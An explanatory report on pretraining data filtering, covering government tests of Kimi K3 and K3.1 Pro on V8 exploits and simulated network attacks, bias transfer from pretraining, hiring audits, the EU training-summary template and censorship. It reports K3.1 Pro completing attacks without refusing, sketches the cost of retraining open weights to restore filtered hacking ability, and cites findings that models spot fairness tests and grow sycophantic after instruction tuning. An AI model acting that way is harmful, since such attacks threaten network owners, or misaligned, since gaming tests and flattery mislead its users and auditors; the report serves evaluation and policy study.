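In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a test called ExploitBench to evaluate K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps such as reaching the faulty code or causing a crash.

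*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the final step of running its own code, which the leading US models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed a third of the exploits on Moonshot's test, so that test may be easier, perhaps because of its hints or its choice of software. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on V8.

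The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks.

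After Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, AISI tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports the results. Claude Mythos 5 is a June 2026 model with access restricted by Anthropic. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the figures. On a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so.

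The test had too few successes to show which of the two models is better, but it does show that K3.1 Pro can carry out long attacks after filtering, at about $42 per successful attack. AISI cautions that the networks had no active defenders and that success does not prove a model could break into a well-defended network. AISI tested only the released version, so the results can't show how much the filter helped.

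These results are consistent with Moonshot's policy of staying behind the best closed models. But that policy allows Moonshot to release more capable models whenever closed models improve. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The policy also treats open and closed models of equal ability as equally risky. Anthropic can monitor how people use Mythos 5 and block dangerous requests, whereas nobody can withdraw K3.1 Pro from people who have downloaded it.

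K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. Removing hacking material had not made the model less willing to hack, which is what O'Brien's explanation of the biology results would predict.

### Restoring what the filter removed

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it gave no independent evidence that the filter would withstand retraining, and Antipov wrote that nobody yet knew how hard the lost ability would be to restore. The biology experiments allow a rough guess at the computing cost. Maiwald and colleagues put a full retraining run for O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $50. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, 15 times as many, so processing the same amount of text would cost roughly $750.

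The true cost would be higher. Even at one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so retraining requires many linked processors and people who know how to run them. Text alone might not be enough, because Moonshot removed practice tasks as well as documents. Someone would have to build new tasks with working software and a way to check each exploit. A well-funded criminal group or a government could probably do this, but most attackers would have little reason to, since the filter removed so little of the ability, and better tools or more attempts might make up for the loss.

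### What other leading developers disclose

Moonshot published scores with and without the filter. Maier calls this comparison rare and suggests asking other developers to provide it. The leading US companies have disclosed much less about their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found almost nothing on how the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini filtered pretraining text, and Meta's Llama 3 team only labelled toxic text.

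OpenAI was just as vague about ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Anthropic's detailed results on weapons knowledge came from an experimental model. Outsiders can't tell from any of these statements how much hacking material a company removed from a commercial model, or how that affected the model's coding.

Moonshot's own disclosure has a similar gap. The company says K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills, and it reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. To show that filtering didn't weaken those skills, Moonshot would need to compare K3.1 Pro's score with the unfiltered version's.

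### The case for leaving security knowledge in

People who defend software need to know how attackers break it. A security team with a thousand reported flaws has to decide which to repair first, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous. The team can also rerun the exploit after the repair to check that it no longer works. A model trained without hacking material might still suggest a repair but would be worse at judging whether the repair was urgent or complete.

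Moonshot defends releasing open weights by arguing that they let more organisations inspect their own code, including old systems that seldom get a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private code to another company.

Removing attack material may hurt defenders less than this argument implies. K3.1 Pro scored 64% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% on the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to measure how well models find and fix flaws. DeepSeek's model did better on Moonshot's exploit test, but only by one task, which could be chance. The filter may have reduced the ability to write exploits more than the ability to repair flaws, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

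Governments face the same difficulty when they write rules. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The restrictions could also keep those tools from foreign companies that want to check their own software.

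## What downstream developers inherit and what they are told

Most organisations that use general-purpose models did not train them. A hospital, bank or employer takes a finished model and adapts it, either by fine-tuning it on its own data or by writing instructions in a prompt. Researchers disagree about how much bias from pretraining remains after adaptation. In experiments, fine-tuning can overwrite a bias that the new data contradict, but it often leaves a bias that the new data don't address. A firm that only writes prompts can't retrain the model to remove a bias, so it depends more on the developer's choices, which the developer rarely explains.

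### Language models fine-tuned for one task

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into later tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) using RoBERTa, a language model older than today's chatbots. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to judge whether comments by Wikipedia editors were toxic.

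Before fine-tuning, they tried to remove the model's gender bias with a published method that changes the list of numbers representing each piece of text:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}-\gamma\sum_{j}(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original list, and the $\mathbf{v}_j$ are directions that separate male from female wording. With $\gamma=1$, the method removes everything along those directions. As intended, this weakened the pretrained model's link between "she" and "nurse". But the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's occupation if the biography had originally said "he". Even with $\gamma=50$, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original pattern.

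A version of RoBERTa with no pretraining developed much the same pattern (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce it. Steed's team concluded that developers should pay more attention to their fine-tuning data.

That advice was hard to follow. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the results. In the toxicity task, the team removed every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay". This eliminated the usual pattern of bias in the model without pretraining but hardly affected the pretrained one, which labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. That association evidently came from pretraining, so some bias does transfer.

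Steed and colleagues also changed the model but not its pretraining data, so their results don't show that curating those data would be useless. An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported more encouraging results for early intervention. The researchers fine-tuned a model with an explicit penalty for bias, then fine-tuned it again on a new task without the penalty, and found that some of the reduction in bias could carry over.

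### What fine-tuning overwrites in image models

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple classifier to explain how a bias can survive. The classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. For each example, fine-tuning changes the weights like this:

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}-\eta\,(\hat{y}_i-y_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

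$\mathbf{x}_i$ lists the example's features, $y_i$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose one feature records whether a picture contains a yellow square. If no fine-tuning picture has one, that feature is always 0, and fine-tuning never changes its weight.

The team found something similar in full-sized image models. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a model on them, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without squares. Adding a square to a test picture then caused more mistakes in this model than in models pretrained without squares. Fine-tuning on pictures with squares scattered at random removed the bias when training could change every layer of the model, but some bias remained when it could change only the last layer.

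A more realistic bias also persisted after retraining. Salman and colleagues pretrained a model on faces in which old men and young women were overrepresented, then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The model still tended to judge men as old.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one model to classify faces by gender, which should make it rely heavily on gender, and compared it with less biased models. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the gender-trained model was no more biased than the others on seven of 11 features, such as whether a person wore glasses, but was more biased on the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes. With about 4,000 images, the extra bias disappeared even for eye bags, the worst case.

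The pair also corrected bias by changing the mix of fine-tuning images. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a widely used pretrained model learned to detect eye bags mostly on men. The table shows the results as they raised women's share in the fine-tuning images. Accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The gap is the rate at which the model wrongly detected eye bags on women minus the rate for men.

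| Women's share of fine-tuning faces with eye bags | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A small change to the fine-tuning data also helped with household objects from poorer countries. A model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128 images recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street objects when about 13 of those images came from Dollar Street, and 21.7% when about 26 did. The second score was higher than the 13.1% for a model pretrained on images from more varied countries but fine-tuned with only about 13 from Dollar Street, though all three scores are poor.

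Wang and Russakovsky think Salman's team found more lasting bias because the team froze most of the model's layers. That explains part of the difference, but Salman's team also found bias that remained after retraining every layer when the new images lacked the relevant feature. Both sets of results suggest that a developer can correct a bias it knows about and has suitable examples for, but they offer little help with a bias nobody has noticed.

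### Models used by prompting

Many firms now adapt a model only by writing a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and "he" or "she". The model had to choose which worker the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the team measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she".

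In two model families, the pretrained version and the version taught to follow instructions had nearly identical patterns of bias across occupations, with correlations of at least 0.98. After instruction training, average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B.

The pattern also stayed much the same when the team prompted the model for an answer instead of comparing the probabilities it assigned to possible continuations. A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, but the amount of bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%.

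Prompts meant to reduce bias had mixed results. In Llama 3 8B, one such prompt lowered the average only from 27.8% to 25.8%. A method that first replaces the terms with neutral placeholders lowered it to 5.7%, but barely weakened the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon. A firm can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on another.

Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives better evidence about causes because its researchers swapped instruction datasets between models. After the swap, the models kept most of their cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement).

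Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked stereotypes across more than 780 saved versions of models with up to 13 billion parameters. One test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one without the stereotype. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining. Post-training barely changed the overall score.

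A study comparing 25 data mixtures concludes that developers must reduce bias during pretraining, but its results don't show how. Keeping only the tenth of documents that DCLM's quality classifier ranked highest raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds varied by 3.9 points, so chance could explain both changes. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of the study's tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other.

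A bias can also start in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that models straight from pretraining almost never gave in to misleading cues such as a suggested answer. In one comparison of training stages, cues initially changed 5.3% of the answers the model had known, but 57.7% after developers taught it to follow instructions. Pretraining can also affect post-training through the reward models that developers often use to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that these models have lasting biases from their own pretraining.

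### A firm that screens job applications

Suppose a firm wants to use a general-purpose model to decide which applicants get a phone interview. The firm can prompt the model but can't see or change its parameters.

The firm can test for bias by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, with 24,024 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

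Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. The later models probably had different pretraining data as well, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. It does show that a stereotype in a model's word associations doesn't always lead to the same bias in its decisions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women, and suggests that the direction of the bias can also depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

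The firm needs a lot of pairs to measure a gap this small. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets an interview, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named one does, and $n$ the total, then:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{margin of error}\approx\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The model therefore treated the two applicants differently in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, the firm would get these margins:

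| Pairs tested | Margin of error, percentage points | Would a gap of 2.12 points show? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 | Probably not |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | Probably |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | Almost certainly |
| 24,024 | 0.3 | Almost certainly |

A test with 200 pairs could easily miss a gap larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies.

The design of the test matters as well. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models in hiring, lending and medical triage. When identical applications with different names were placed side by side, the models rated them equally every time and nearly always identified the exercise as a fairness test. The firm would learn little from such a test, so it should mix strong and weak applications and give each group of names the same mix. In one of the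 paper's comparisons, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but their names had been attached to weaker applications. With matching applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The hiring results were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the largest penalty an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for any group, but the lending and triage results were not. The models also ranked the first applicant on the list about a ninth of a place higher.

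Vohra and Ravikiran say that an audit certifies only the format and wording it tests. This is sensible, though changing the wording made no measurable difference in their own experiment. Names are a weak signal of race, which is a more serious limit. The firm should also test cover letters in different dialects, foreign qualifications and career breaks.

The firm can correct several problems without retraining the model. It can shuffle the order of applicants, hide their names, and keep a recruiter's opinion out of the prompt so that the model doesn't just repeat it. Hiding names still leaves other clues to an applicant's gender, as the biographies without pronouns showed. The firm can also choose another model, or fine-tune the current one if the provider allows it. Fine-tuning needs good examples, though, and the firm's past hiring decisions may be biased.

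Without information about the training data, the firm can't tell why the model makes a particular mistake. Suppose the model marks down degrees from Nigerian universities. The developer may have collected few Nigerian pages, a filter may have removed them, or post-training may have led the model to give unfamiliar institutions lower ratings. The firm can add an explanation of Nigerian degrees to its prompt, but it doesn't know whether applicants from Ghana or Bangladesh have the same problem. A description of what the filters removed would help the firm decide where to look. Public test applications may also be in the training data, so the model could do well on them partly because it has seen them before.

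Software suppliers face legal risks. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues describe the case as the first to target algorithmic hiring decisions so broadly.

### Disclosure and evaluation instead of certification

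*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can honestly certify a general-purpose model as fair, though the firm might prefer such a certificate from the provider. Whether an outcome is fair depends on who is affected, what is at stake and how people use the result. A general-purpose model has many uses that its provider can't foresee, so no single standard for its outputs can cover them all. The law can still require providers and users to collect and share the information needed to find unfairness in each setting.

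A model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to do useful work such as finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes. Toxicity filters can cause the same problem for content moderation.

Under their proposal, a provider would study how its training decisions affect fairness in later uses, or reveal enough for outsiders to do so. It would also disclose which organisations use its model and for what. Those organisations would disclose what they use the model for, how it adapts to individual users and which social groups those users belong to. They would test it before and after release, on real and artificial data, and let outsiders test it too.

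Disclosing who uses a model could reveal a harm that no single firm would see. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance could be one in ten. Each employer, testing only its own decisions, would find the same 10% rate in both cases.

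The proposal has drawbacks, several of which Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Publishing information doesn't help an applicant who has no way to challenge a decision. Recording users' race, sexuality or immigration status can expose them to surveillance. Small firms may struggle with the paperwork, which would favour large ones, so the team wants duties to depend on the possible harm and the firm's resources. Sharing responsibility with a model's users could also give providers an excuse, although the team says it does not want to absolve providers.

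A further objection is that some faults are visible before anyone chooses a use, such as C4's word list removing harmless pages about gay people, or a dataset having almost no Maori. These facts don't prove that a particular product will be unfair, but its makers can use them to decide what to test.

Raman's team nevertheless does not call for disclosure of pretraining data. It notes that companies often consider the data proprietary and that researchers don't yet know how to interpret it well. The mixed results on bias transfer support the second reason. But researchers learned what they know about C4 and LAION because they could examine those datasets, so waiting for better methods before asking for disclosure could delay the development of those methods.

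### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, including for open-weight models. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025.

The first part of the template identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types and approximate amounts of training data. The second lists the sources, including large public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and text written by other AI models. For web pages, the provider must name the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it collected from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third describes how the provider respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

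The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Providers of models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, so a firm that uses one of these models may have no summary to read yet.

The template is much too coarse to answer the hiring firm's questions. For text, it has only three size bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the Common Pile's 460 billion tokens and DCLM's 3.8 trillion would fall in the same band. The list of domains could show that a provider used few Nigerian sites, but small sites may not make the list, and a large international site can contain text from anywhere. Providers don't have to report how often each filter removed text about women, gay people or speakers of a dialect. They don't have to list individual works either,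 which limits the template's use in copyright disputes.

The firm would learn more from a short table showing what each filter removed, broken down by topic, dialect and group, like those researchers made for C4. A provider could publish such a table without releasing the text or revealing much about how it built the model.

### Filters in the hands of censors

A summary of what a provider removed would also help people detect political censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work just as well for governments and companies that want to control information. A filter can remove reports of a massacre in the same way it removes instructions for a weapon. They count such control as misuse when it violates human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge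 the decision.

Their evidence comes mainly from China, where rules introduced in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 Financial Times article reporting that Chinese AI companies filter out problematic information and build lists of sensitive keywords. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved training text. Regulators also reportedly make companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

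Censorship can affect models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available for training. Collecting more of that text would not solve the problem, because the reports missing from it were never available to collect.

One reply is that censors have other tools. A government can ban foreign models, and a company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions in minutes, as Elon Musk's company apparently did with Grok. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that pretraining filters require far more money, skill and access than these methods. Much of their evidence concerns the easier methods, so it doesn't show that better filters have made censorship worse. But filters have a deeper effect, because they keep the knowledge out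 of the model.

The same weaknesses that limit filters as a safeguard also make them less effective for censorship. Anyone can put a banned newspaper article into the prompt, and someone with an open-weight model can train it on the missing history, as researchers did with biology. Well-known events also appear in so many kinds of text that a filter would struggle to remove every mention. None of this helps people who can use only a government-approved chatbot and don't know that anything is missing.

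Laws and courts in democracies give only partial protection against such abuse. Ball and Hackemann note that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a company that slants its own model. Some people would abandon safety training because they think adults should decide for themselves what to read. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unsafe models can help criminals and have harmed vulnerable users.

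They call instead for competition between models, public education, independent audits and standard tests for missing or slanted information. The tests matter most when a provider won't cooperate, because outsiders can run them without seeing the training data. The EU template would not replace these tests, because providers use it to describe how they removed illegal content but not what lawful content they left out.
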